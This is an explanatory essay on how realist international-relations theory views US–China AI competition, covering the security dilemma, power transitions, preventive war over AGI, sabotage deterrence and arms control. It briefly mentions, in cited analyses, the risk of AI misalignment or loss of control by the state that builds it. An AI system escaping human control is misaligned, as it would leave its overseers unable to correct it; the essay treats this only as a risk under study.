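# Realist International-Relations Theory and US–China AI Competition

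## What is realism, and why does it expect the United States and China to compete over AI?

Realism is a school of thought in international relations. Realists explain what states do by their need to protect themselves in a world with no government above them, and give much less weight to ideology, leaders or forms of government. They trace their ideas back to Thucydides, a Greek historian of the fifth century BC, but the modern theory owes most to Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist whose *Theory of International Politics* came out in 1979. Today's realists write a great deal about the United States and China, and increasingly about the two countries' contest over artificial intelligence (AI). AI matters to realists because it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A government that wants either wealth or armed strength therefore has reason to want AI and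 to worry if a rival has more of it.

### Anarchy, self-help and relative gains

Realists start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce their agreements. John Mearsheimer, a University of Chicago political scientist and probably the best-known living realist, explains it in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for John Mearsheimer* as the opposite of hierarchy. It does not mean chaos. A state facing an invasion has no police to call, only allies who may not come. Each state therefore has to see to its own safety, which realists call self-help. Defense Priorities (2024), a Washington think tank, uses a phrase from Waltz's theory to describe states as, at a minimum, "security-seeking".

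Self-help changes how a state looks at a bargain. Suppose that an agreement on AI would make the American economy 5% richer and the Chinese economy 10% richer. Both gain, so on ordinary economic reasoning both should sign. A realist in Washington asks instead about relative gains, meaning what the United States gains compared with its rival, because China could turn the difference into missiles and ships later on. The worry applies to democracies and dictatorships alike. In a talk that The Singju Post transcribed, Mearsheimer says that this is the part that annoys Western audiences most. (Liberal institutionalists, who think that rules and repeated dealings let self-interested states cooperate despite anarchy, doubt that relative gains matter so much in practice.)

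### How much power is enough?

Realists agree up to this point and then split over how much power a state should want.

Mearsheimer argues, in a theory called offensive realism, that states seek as much power as they can get because only dominance makes them safe. A summary from MIT Seminar XXI lists the theory's five assumptions: no higher authority protects states; every great power has some ability to attack; no state can be certain of another's intentions; all states want to survive; and they act rationally to that end. These assumptions don't make any state aggressive by nature, but a government that cannot know what a strong neighbour will want in twenty years can reliably protect itself only by being much stronger, and it is safest if it dominates its region. In The National Interest's *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, Mearsheimer predicted that China would try to dominate its region,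 as the United States had done, and that Washington and China's neighbours would form a coalition to stop it.

Mearsheimer still treats great-power competition as certain and war as a constant possibility. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (Mearsheimer, 2026) covers 226 years of that competition and looks ahead another fifty. According to the account of the same title in India's World, he counts nine great-power wars between 1800 and 1945 and finds security competition in every period since, whether the world had one great power, two or several. He now counts three, with China a close second to the United States and Russia well behind. He does not expect China to overtake the United States by 2076, because China's population is shrinking and ageing while the United States can add people through immigration. He still thinks at least one major US–China crisis in that time is "likely,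 maybe even highly likely", probably around Taiwan or in the South or East China Sea.

In an interview with Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, John Mearsheimer said AI changes very little in the realist account (Liu, Zhao and Yang, 2024, *John Mearsheimer says he hopes future China-US ties could prove him wrong*). AI could change how states compete, as nuclear weapons did, but states would still have no "night watchman" to protect them, so they would keep competing. The comparison with nuclear weapons can also support the view that AI matters more than he suggests. By his count, the great powers fought nine wars in the 145 years before 1945, and the United States and the Soviet Union then went through the whole Cold War without fighting each other directly. Someone who mainly wants to know whether there will be a war could reasonably care more about a change in how states compete than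 about the fact that they still compete.

Defensive realists accept anarchy and self-help but don't conclude that states must seek dominance. They argue that states seek enough power to be safe, and that seeking more often makes them less safe because other states arm and ally against any state that looks likely to dominate. Their usual example is Germany before 1914, which wanted more security than its neighbours could grant without feeling exposed, and ended up encircled.

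Offensive and defensive realists would therefore give a government different advice about AI. An offensive realist who saw AI as a major source of power would tell Washington to get as far ahead as it could and keep China from getting what it needs to build AI. A defensive realist would ask how much safer the extra lead would make the United States once China had reacted to it.

### The security dilemma

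Defensive realists' most useful concept, the security dilemma, describes that reaction. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so the other responds in kind. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet that could do so could also raid German trade and cut off German colonies, whatever the British intended.

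Jervis begins with a milder problem, Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will go for the rabbit, and the worse it would be to go hungry, the less doubt it takes to make him leave. For states, going hungry means being disarmed while the rival is armed. Jervis mentions the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the country could live with a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. Much of the argument over AI depends on the same estimate of how bad it would be to come second.

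Jervis argues that the dilemma's severity depends on two variables. One is the offence–defence balance, which is whether the technology of the day makes it easier to attack or to defend. He splits this into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces that exist, it is better to strike first or to wait.

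The cost of offsetting a rival's spending determines whether an arms race slows or accelerates. Suppose a state needs *k* dollars to offset each new dollar its rival spends. One side adds $100 million, the other responds with *k* times that amount, and each later response is *k* times the one before. If *k* is 0.5, the additions are $100 million, $50 million, $25 million and so on, and the two sides together never spend more than $200 million extra. If *k* is 1.2, the additions are $100 million, $120 million, $144 million and keep growing. The advantage of striking first matters more in a crisis, because if the first strike wins, even a government that wants peace has a reason to attack before its rival does.

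The second variable is whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Jervis's clearest example is nuclear missiles. Land-based missiles can hit the other side's missiles, so each side's build-up threatens the other. The submarine-launched missiles of the 1970s were poor weapons against submarines, so either side could build as many as it liked, purely to deter, without giving the other a military reason to respond.

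Put together, the two variables give four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and act like aggressors. Close to Europe before 1914. | A dilemma, but a milder one. Each side can be fairly safe with similar forces. Most of history. |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No dilemma, but aggression may pay. Peaceful states can buy defensive arms and watch for warning signs. | Doubly stable. Aggressors give themselves away by what they buy. |

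Jervis argues that in 1914 trenches and machine guns gave the defence a huge advantage, and that the European powers could have had the doubly stable world if they had understood this. They believed the opposite, because Bismarck's wars had been short and cheap, and they rushed to attack. Leaders act on what they believe about a technology, and their beliefs about modern AI have not yet been tested in a war between great powers. AI also seems to do poorly on the second variable, whether offence can be told apart from defence. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, expects AI systems to find software flaws that no human can see, according to Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024). A defender would use that ability to patch the flaws, and an attacker would use it to get in.

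The scheme needs two qualifications before it is applied to China. First, Jervis himself did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War, which Gavin recalls being surprised to learn in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. The concept fits states that would both settle for what they have. If Beijing and Washington want incompatible things over Taiwan, reassurance about weapons will not remove the quarrel. Second, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, modelled two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states did best when defence had a strong advantage, as Jervis would expect. But their welfare followed a U-shape as attack got easier, so past some point a further shift towards the attacker left them better off. This result comes from a model, but it does undercut the assumption that every gain for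 the offence is harmful.

### Who starts the war: the challenger or the leader?

Anarchy is constant, so it cannot explain why war comes in one decade rather than another. Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958, tries to explain the timing. Organski thought the dangerous period was the power transition, when a rising state catches up with the dominant one. While one state is clearly on top, no other state can challenge it. As a dissatisfied challenger draws level, it gains the means to change an order whose rules other states wrote to suit themselves, so Organski expected the challenger to start the war.

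Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), expects the leading state to start a war. A rising state should wait, since its odds improve every year, but a state that is still strong and foresees a deep decline has a motive to fight now. Copeland's theory therefore suggests that Washington is more likely than Beijing to start a war, the opposite of what Organski's suggests.

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that most scholars treat AI as one more capability or as a matter for one sector, when it affects the sources of national power themselves. Power transition theorists usually define power as roughly population times output per person times the government's ability to mobilise what the country produces. AI could raise output per person by making workers more productive, and could strengthen the government's ability to mobilise that output by helping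 officials tax, plan and police. Population might matter less if software does work that once needed people. That would weaken Mearsheimer's forecast that China will not catch up by 2076, which relies on population.

The paper is conceptual and measures none of this. A transition depends on the difference between the two countries' growth rates, and AI affects both. Nobody knows which it will raise more. If the United States extends its lead, the transition may never happen, but China would then be the state that foresees decline and has Copeland's motive for fighting early.

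### The Thucydides trap

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, popularized these ideas as the Thucydides trap, the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The name comes from Thucydides, who wrote that the rise of Athens, and Sparta's fear of it, made war inevitable. Allison (2020), in *The U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, counts sixteen such rivalries in the past 500 years, twelve of which ended in war. He names three drivers. The material driver is the actual shift in power. The psychological driver is fear in the ruling state and arrogance in the rising one. The political driver is that no leader can risk letting a domestic rival sound tougher on national security. Under these conditions, a third party's provocation, or an accident like the assassination of 1914, can pull both powers into a war that neither wanted.

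Allison insists that he is not predicting war. Four of his cases ended without one, including the case in which the United States overtook Britain. During that transition, the British learned to distinguish their vital interests from merely customary ones.

The first objection is that Allison's count of twelve wars in sixteen cases, which seems to imply a 75% risk, depends on who counts as rising or ruling, and Allison made those choices himself. He lists the First World War as a rising Germany against a ruling Britain. Copeland argues instead that Germany, the strongest military power on the Continent, struck before Russia could outgrow it. Both of Allison's cases from after 1945 ended peacefully, which may owe more to nuclear weapons than to statecraft. Allison still leads with the twelve-in-sixteen figure, though he concedes that he did not build the case file for statistical analysis.

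Thucydides' Greek is closer to "forced them into war" than to "made war inevitable", and his account is full of decisions. Corinth lobbied Sparta to fight, the Spartan king Archidamus argued for delay, and the assembly voted. Athanassios Platias and Vasilis Trigkas ask in the title of a 2021 article whether this was inadvertent escalation or a war of choice. If it was a choice, the original case does not illustrate the accidental slide into war that Allison fears. In a 2024 genealogy, Matthew Hamilton and Mark Fisher trace where "rise-and-fall theory", the family of ideas to which the trap belongs, came from and how it took hold. Those are fair questions to ask about the trap, since presidents now quote it as ancient wisdom.

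In *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Allison and Schmidt (2020) "sound an alarm" about a race that the United States "can and must win". The essay describes China as a full-spectrum peer on course to overtake the United States in applying AI within the decade. It also treats AI as a way for the Communist Party to keep control of 1.4 billion people, which is what power transition theorists call political capacity. Although Allison and Schmidt also worry about an unconstrained arms race, their essay is a good example of the ruling power's fear that Allison elsewhere lists among the causes of war.

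By November 2024, Allison's emphasis had shifted. According to Russia Matters, he warned at a Harvard event with Schmidt that a lead in artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) could widen, because the leader would use the technology to innovate even faster. A state that feared being permanently behind might then attack first. This is very close to Copeland's argument, with AI as the reason for the expected decline. Allison and Schmidt also called for agreed limits on autonomous weapons.

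In the 2025 article *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* ("Beyond the Thucydides Trap?"), Cai, who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, agrees that AI sharpens the rivalry in military strength, chips and technical standards. But Cai thinks AI also ties the rivals together, because no country makes the whole chip supply chain, both face the same risk of accidents, and their researchers build on one another's work. Cai calls the result "symbiotic competition". The supply chain is the weak point in this argument, because the article itself describes how Washington used China's dependence on foreign chips to put pressure on it, and how Huawei responded by designing its own. At least some of the dependence is therefore now a reason to separate.

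Chinese leaders have taken up Allison's phrase. Xi Jinping told a visiting American senator in October 2023 that the trap was "not inevitable", according to Harvard Kennedy School, and in May 2026 he asked Donald Trump in Beijing whether their countries could overcome it. An analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations noted that the question presupposes China's continued rise. Xi answered his own question at the White House on 24 September 2026, when he said, "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome." In the same speech, published by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone as *Remarks at Arrival Ceremony at the White House* (2026), he also said that the two countries should compete like runners, not wrestlers, and should keep AI under human control.

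Allison could agree with everything in the speech. An offensive realist would discount it, since no state can be certain of another's intentions, and Jervis would add that even a sincere leader cannot bind his successors. Mearsheimer told Liu and colleagues that he would be proved wrong if China kept rising and still got along with the United States.

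## Does AI shift the balance of power, and does it make an arms race or war more likely?

Whether the United States and China can avoid Allison's trap depends partly on how AI affects the balance of power, meaning the distribution of military and economic strength among states. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) gave one of the first detailed answers. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who later worked at the Pentagon, relies more on research into how armed forces adopt new inventions than on realist doctrine. He disagrees with Waltz, who had suggested that states quickly copy one another's military technology. He writes about narrow AI rather than general AI, meaning software for one kind of task, such as picking out vehicles in drone footage.

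### Why having the technology isn't enough

Horowitz compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which he calls enabling technologies because they improve many other things. An army can use AI to steer a drone, sort through video or help a commander coordinate a battle. A country's AI is therefore much harder to count than its submarines.

Horowitz uses his own adoption capacity theory to work out who benefits. It has two main factors. The first is financial, and covers what the hardware costs and whether a commercial market helps to pay for it. The second is organisational, and covers how far an armed force must rethink its main job and whose careers suffer when it does.

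His best example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships, so it saw carriers mainly as a base for planes that spotted targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as floating airfields, which changed naval warfare. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to master carriers and failed.

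Under this theory, the leading military power, which in 2018 was the United States, is more at risk from its own habits than other countries are from theirs. Horowitz points out that the US Navy had passed over an armed, stealthy drone and bought one that refuels piloted aircraft.

He then describes two possible outcomes. In the first, the AI that matters to armies is mostly commercial. Companies copy each other for profit and publish much of their work, so the technology spreads fast and no one leads for long. Many countries compete, as they did over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century, and the military gap between the United States and China narrows. In the second, the important military uses have no civilian counterpart, or need so much computing power that only the richest can afford it. AI then spreads slowly, and the leader gains a first-mover advantage, the lasting benefit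 of having a technology before rivals do.

Horowitz expects security dilemmas whether AI spreads slowly or quickly. If it spreads slowly, each government fears that the other will gain a lead it could not copy. If it spreads quickly, each has to move fast just to keep up. Neither can easily measure the other's progress, because nobody can watch an algorithm being built as they can an aircraft carrier, so both will tend to assume the worst.

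### Which scenario fits 2026?

Some of Horowitz's evidence is now out of date, including a survey in which only half of AI researchers expected a machine to write a bestseller by 2049. His two scenarios have held up better, though the world of late 2026 has features of both.

Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and the best of them are only months behind the best American ones. American companies use them too, including Airbnb and DoorDash, according to a congressional report covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). This looks like Horowitz's first scenario, except that the follower is giving its technology to the leader. But in autumn 2026 Beijing announced draft export controls that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, read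 as a possible turn away from open-weight models.

The evidence for the second scenario is mostly about computing power. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and Washington has tried to slow China by restricting its access to them. Horowitz noted that a finished model needs much less computing power to run than to train, which should help countries that copy. But this helps less if a government wants to run many thousands of AI agents at once, since that also requires many chips.

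AI that speeds up AI research could make leads last even longer. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. Allison warned that a lead could widen in this way. But if Chinese laboratories get the same speed-up, the gap may stay the same in months, though six months would then represent twice as much progress as before.

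RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead that reinforces itself and lasts. Horowitz thought in 2018 that no country was likely to get far enough ahead in general AI to lock in its position before others caught up. He may still be right, but his prediction is less certain than it was. For now, finished models spread quickly, unlike the means of making new ones.

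A lead would also have to become power somehow. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) starts from the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists or is about to, and sets out five mechanisms by which it could affect the rivalry:

- faster economic growth and more productive capacity
- influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
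- downstream political effects

The fourth could clearly hurt the country that develops AGI first, and so could the fifth if AGI disrupted that country's society badly enough. CNAS doesn't expect the other three to work automatically either, because AGI would have to do specific valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives. Britain's early lead in aircraft carriers shows that being first doesn't guarantee a lasting advantage.

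### Is this an arms race?

Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that the contest is not an arms race, though politicians often call it one. He uses a 1979 definition by Michael Wallace, who reserved the term for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast because each is pressuring the other. Wallace took 4 to 5% a year, after inflation, as normal growth, compared with more than 10%, and sometimes as much as 25%, in an arms race. Against this, Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1% and called the contest an "adoption competition", which is close to Horowitz's view.

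Whether the US and China are in an AI arms race depends partly on how the term is defined. Private companies account for most AI investment, and Scharre doesn't count it as arms spending because most of it doesn't go into weapons. But a Chinese planner can't know what the models in an American data centre will be doing in five years, and may well count it anyway. Kot argued in 2025 that this difficulty of telling civilian from military AI drives the rivalry. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe also find the two hard to tell apart in their chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Civilian and military versions often work identically, they find, so checking on a rival would mean prying into its military and economic secrets. If so, two countries could frighten each other as badly as in an arms race even if their defence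 budgets barely changed.

Scharre calls the competition a security dilemma and worries particularly about speed. If one side lets machines make battlefield decisions because they are faster, the other may feel that it has to do the same, even if the machines' decisions are worse. Both could then end up in wars that their leaders can't easily control or stop. Stock markets had a similar problem when automated trading contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading, but under anarchy no regulator can do the same for armies.

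He also expects haste to make armed forces careless about testing. Under schedule pressure, the programme for the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline for the rush. Fear of China would presumably add to this pressure.

### Did Americans invent the race to superintelligence?

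Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, raises a different objection, claiming that mainly American actors created the story of a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work).

A good deal of evidence supports him. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's thinking to a cluster of technology leaders, investors and foundations that included Eric Schmidt and RAND. RAND has since published much of the research on whether such a race could lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recounts that a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI in 2024, and the government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Anthropic, a leading American AI company, has published a scenario in which loopholes in chip controls let Chinese firms overtake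 America and authoritarian governments set the rules.

Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI. Influential people in China seem more likely than their US counterparts to doubt that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence, according to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. RAND (2026) describes a "pentathlon" of races, with separate ones for developing AGI, for military use and for adoption across the economy, and by Chan's account Beijing cares much more about adoption than about AGI.

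The best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh is China's 2017 national AI strategy, published years before most American officials had heard of AGI. Horowitz notes that it aimed to "build China's first mover advantage" and to lead the world in AI. The strategy shows that Beijing needed no American encouragement to compete, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim about superintelligence, because it was a plan for AI in general. CNAS also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, although it isn't the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley. Chinese reactions to ChatGPT, which Zeng examined in 2025, are harder to count as evidence for either side. Chinese companies hurried to match the American product, as one would expect whether they were responding to a story about a race or just to a very good product.

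Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is therefore plausible for superintelligence but much weaker for AI as a whole. A defensive realist could argue that the United States created its own security dilemma over superintelligence, because it cut off chips to China to win a race China had not entered, and so gave China a reason to enter it. An offensive realist would reply that China was always going to want whatever made the United States strong.

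### Could fear of a rival's lead start a war?

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later, which is the motive Copeland gives to declining powers. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could supply that motive. In the version that RAND later published, which Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes, the risk depends on four variables:

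- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
- how well an attack would work
- what it would cost
- how sure leaders are that conflict with the rival is coming anyway

After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. But they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting AGI. Allison had worried in 2024 about the state that was falling behind. Burdette and Demelash's variables suggest that the leader might be the greater danger because a state that already has AGI may expect an attack to succeed and do it little harm, while the state without AGI would be attacking a rival that is about to become much stronger. Losing a monopoly is also a steep decline, so the finding fits Copeland's theory too. If it is right, the risk of war may be highest after one country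 has reached AGI first, when the other is a few months from catching up.

How fast AI spreads also matters, within countries as much as between them. If AGI takes years to spread through an economy and an army, a government that is behind has time to respond and less reason to fight. If AGI can improve itself and change the military balance within months, that government has much less time to respond.

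Leaders would be acting on guesses about all this. In the RAND version, the risk is highest if they believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive, lasting military advantages. Clark sees an awkward implication that teaching politicians how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and leave each other alone.

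*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, 2026) treats the belief in a lasting first-mover advantage as dangerous in itself, and advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. The RAND study of preventive attack likewise recommends dispersed and hardened data centres. Concentrating computing power might make a lead last, but it also makes an attack easier because the enemy has fewer targets to hit.

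These arguments all rest on scenarios, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that experts' estimates of the risk vary "dramatically". Washington analysts still take the idea seriously. CNAS, for example, urges the government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

### What nuclear weapons change

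James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist, thinks much of this fear rests on a mistake about nuclear weapons. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that these weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A state that could still retaliate after a nuclear attack (a "second-strike capability") is therefore extremely dangerous to invade, however poor or backward it is. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States has not been able to make it give up its weapons programme.

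To change this, AI would have to allow either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon doubts both. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at the same time, in thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The defender could meanwhile add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or keep missile submarines in large lakes, where enemy forces couldn't hunt them. A missile shield would face weapons that change course at random, which better software could do little to predict, and an enemy could get round the shield by smuggling bombs in.

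If Fearon is right, new weapons and faster growth would give the United States much less leverage over China than over a country without nuclear weapons. He sees little reason to race at great cost or to attack first, and worries more about AI helping small groups make biological weapons.

Fearon rules out the conquest of nuclear powers but not war between them. He compares a crisis between two such powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and he gives Taiwan as one example of what they might bid for. He concedes that AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on the island. He guesses that AI will favour the defence overall, because attackers have to cross ground and expose themselves, and because hacking makes any complicated operation less likely to go to plan. A war over Taiwan could still do enormous damage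 without either side conquering the other.

Countermeasures also take time, and building them could itself set off an arms race, as Fearon accepts. Mueller, in another chapter, adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that thinks its rival will soon be capable of a disarming strike could attack first, even if such a strike is impossible in practice. Sarah Kreps therefore sees the long, uncertain period before AGI as the main danger and suggests that faster and more open progress might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees because he expects speed to make companies and governments cut corners.

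In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a 2026 Texas National Security Review article on strategic stability, Horowitz explains that AI could be dangerous early on and helpful later. People who know only a little about AI tend to trust it too much, treating a system that is right 80% of the time as if it were right 95%. With experience they judge it better, and AI that detects missile launches sooner could give leaders more time to think. He worries most about countries that doubt their ability to retaliate. Fearing an attack at machine speed, they might decide to launch as soon as a warning came in, or let subordinates fire without further orders.

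For that reason, Horowitz worries more about North Korea than about the United States. CNAS notes that China is rapidly building up its nuclear forces. By Fearon's and Horowitz's reasoning, a larger and better-hidden arsenal would give Beijing less cause to fear a disarming strike, which could make the AI contest less dangerous, though it would be hard to persuade Washington of that.

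## Why do some realists reject cooperation on AI while others call for it?

Realists who reject cooperation with China on AI and those who call for it mostly judge an agreement by whether it would leave their own state safer than competing would. They disagree about whether a rival would keep its word and how dangerous it would be to continue without an agreement.

### The case for refusing

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the bluntest case against cooperation in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that the United States and China want different world orders and that China is planning for an invasion of Taiwan, so an AI treaty wouldn't remove the cause of the rivalry.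 They also expect China to cheat. American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party could ensure that Chinese companies didn't. They think China wants an agreement because it is behind in leading models and hardware, and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up.

Arms control is mostly for states whose aims conflict, as those of the United States and China do. Washington and Moscow limited their missiles even though they wanted very different worlds. The claim that China would gain from a slowdown depends entirely on China cheating. If both sides kept to the limits, the United States would keep its lead. For that reason, Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second.

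The worry about cheating is harder to answer. Dodge and Hochberg cite the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance and Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles. But they also say that other governments knew about Germany's violations and lacked the will to respond, so Versailles illustrates a problem with enforcement more than with detection. Enforcement could be harder for AI than for battleships, because if a lead in AI helps a country extend that lead, a government that discovers cheating a year late may have no good response left.

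Dodge and Hochberg would deny China the technology, including advanced chips and the tools to make them, and develop American AI as fast as possible instead of negotiating. Much of this policy's appeal is that it doesn't need China's consent. A defensive realist would expect China to respond by building its own supply chain, as Huawei has begun to do. Denial also does nothing to prevent an accident in an American laboratory.

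Maurizio Tinnirello gave offensive realists a more ambitious reason to reject cooperation in a 2019 book chapter on AI and global hegemony. Mearsheimer has long held that no state can dominate the whole world, largely because armies struggle to cross oceans, so great powers settle for dominating their own region. Tinnirello argues that AI offers a route to global dominance. A state that achieved it would have no rival left to fear, and international relations would pass from anarchy to hierarchy. No treaty could offer as much safety, and each government would have to assume that the other saw the same advantage.

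The winner of an AI race may not be able to completely dominate the losers. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons gives one reason for doubt, and *Against racing to AGI* also questions whether such dominance is possible. An offensive realist can reply that a state should go to great lengths to avoid even a small chance of being permanently dominated. That reply is hard to rebut as long as the winner can be sure of controlling the AI it builds.

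### Could anyone check that a rival was keeping to limits?

Dodge and Hochberg say effective verification is impossible because the models are proprietary. Vaynman and Volpe similarly find that inspectors could tell military AI from civilian AI only by gaining access to a rival's secrets.

How hard an agreement is to verify depends on what it limits. A ban on particular military uses would be nearly impossible to verify. A limit on training larger models looks more promising, because governments can look for the chips and electricity that training needs. Inspectors would still need to find out what the chips were doing without copying the work. Craig Martin and Michael Kelly take the optimistic view in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026) that states can constrain the most advanced development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

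Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung are more doubtful in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They question whether states would accept the monitoring, and expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Counting chips might therefore stop working after some years.

Unreleased models also make cooperation harder. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two competing AI developers and found that restraint is harder to sustain when each can hide new capabilities for a while. A longer delay lets a developer that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The model covers firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China. If so, inspectors would need access to what laboratories are running internally, which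 companies and governments would least like to show.

### Threatening sabotage instead

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks proposed a way round the problem with Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They expect a state that sees a rival seeking dominance through superintelligence to sabotage the project, whether by secretly degrading a training run or by physically attacking data centres. If every state expects such sabotage, none should make the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. MAIM does not require trust, and it rests on a premise offensive realists already hold, that any great power will try to stop another from becoming unbeatable.

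In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that MAIM's threat of attack is credible. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to block it. Mazarr's best objection is that mutual assured destruction worked because neither side could get away with striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first the policy. Each side would therefore watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

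Mazarr proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States improve its intelligence on China's, maintain its own investment, and disperse and harden its data centres. Frelinger and Mueller recommend a similar approach. Dispersing and hardening data centres conflicts directly with MAIM, which works only if they stay vulnerable.

Mazarr's approach depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, in "a thousand incremental steps", so that no single moment gives one side total superiority. He concedes that a single, sharp threshold would change this. If AI speeds up AI research enough, those thousand steps could all come within a few months, and a promise not to attack would matter most and be hardest to keep during that period.

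### Cooperation as self-help

Charles Glaser, an American defensive realist, argued in *Realists as Optimists* (1994) that self-help does not always mean competing. He thought realists who oppose arms control focus on the risk that the other side will cheat and overlook the risks of an arms race, in which a state can fall behind or frighten its rival into becoming more dangerous. A state that isn't confident of winning may be safer agreeing to stay level with its rival. It can also learn something from how its rival responds to restraint, since a state bent on expansion would hurt its own plans by faking restraint.

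Dodge and Hochberg's argument looks weaker by Glaser's accounting, because they examine the dangers of a treaty at length but say little about what could go wrong in the race they recommend. Glaser's argument, however, depends on how quickly a country that cheats could turn a secret lead into a decisive one. The risk of cooperating is modest if that takes years, but if it takes weeks, an agreement to stay even may collapse as soon as one side cheats.

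Henry Kissinger, the realist former secretary of state, reached a similar view shortly before he died. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), he and Graham Allison accepted that AI differs from nuclear weapons, since private companies develop it and states can hide it more easily. They still urged Washington and Beijing to start talking about limits at once, because only those two countries could then train the most advanced models. That gave the two governments a limited time to act, which the spread of strong open-weight models has probably shortened.

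Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of a race to superintelligence. The United States could lose, the race could cause a war, or the winner could lose control of the AI. Cold War arms control did not have to deal with the third risk.

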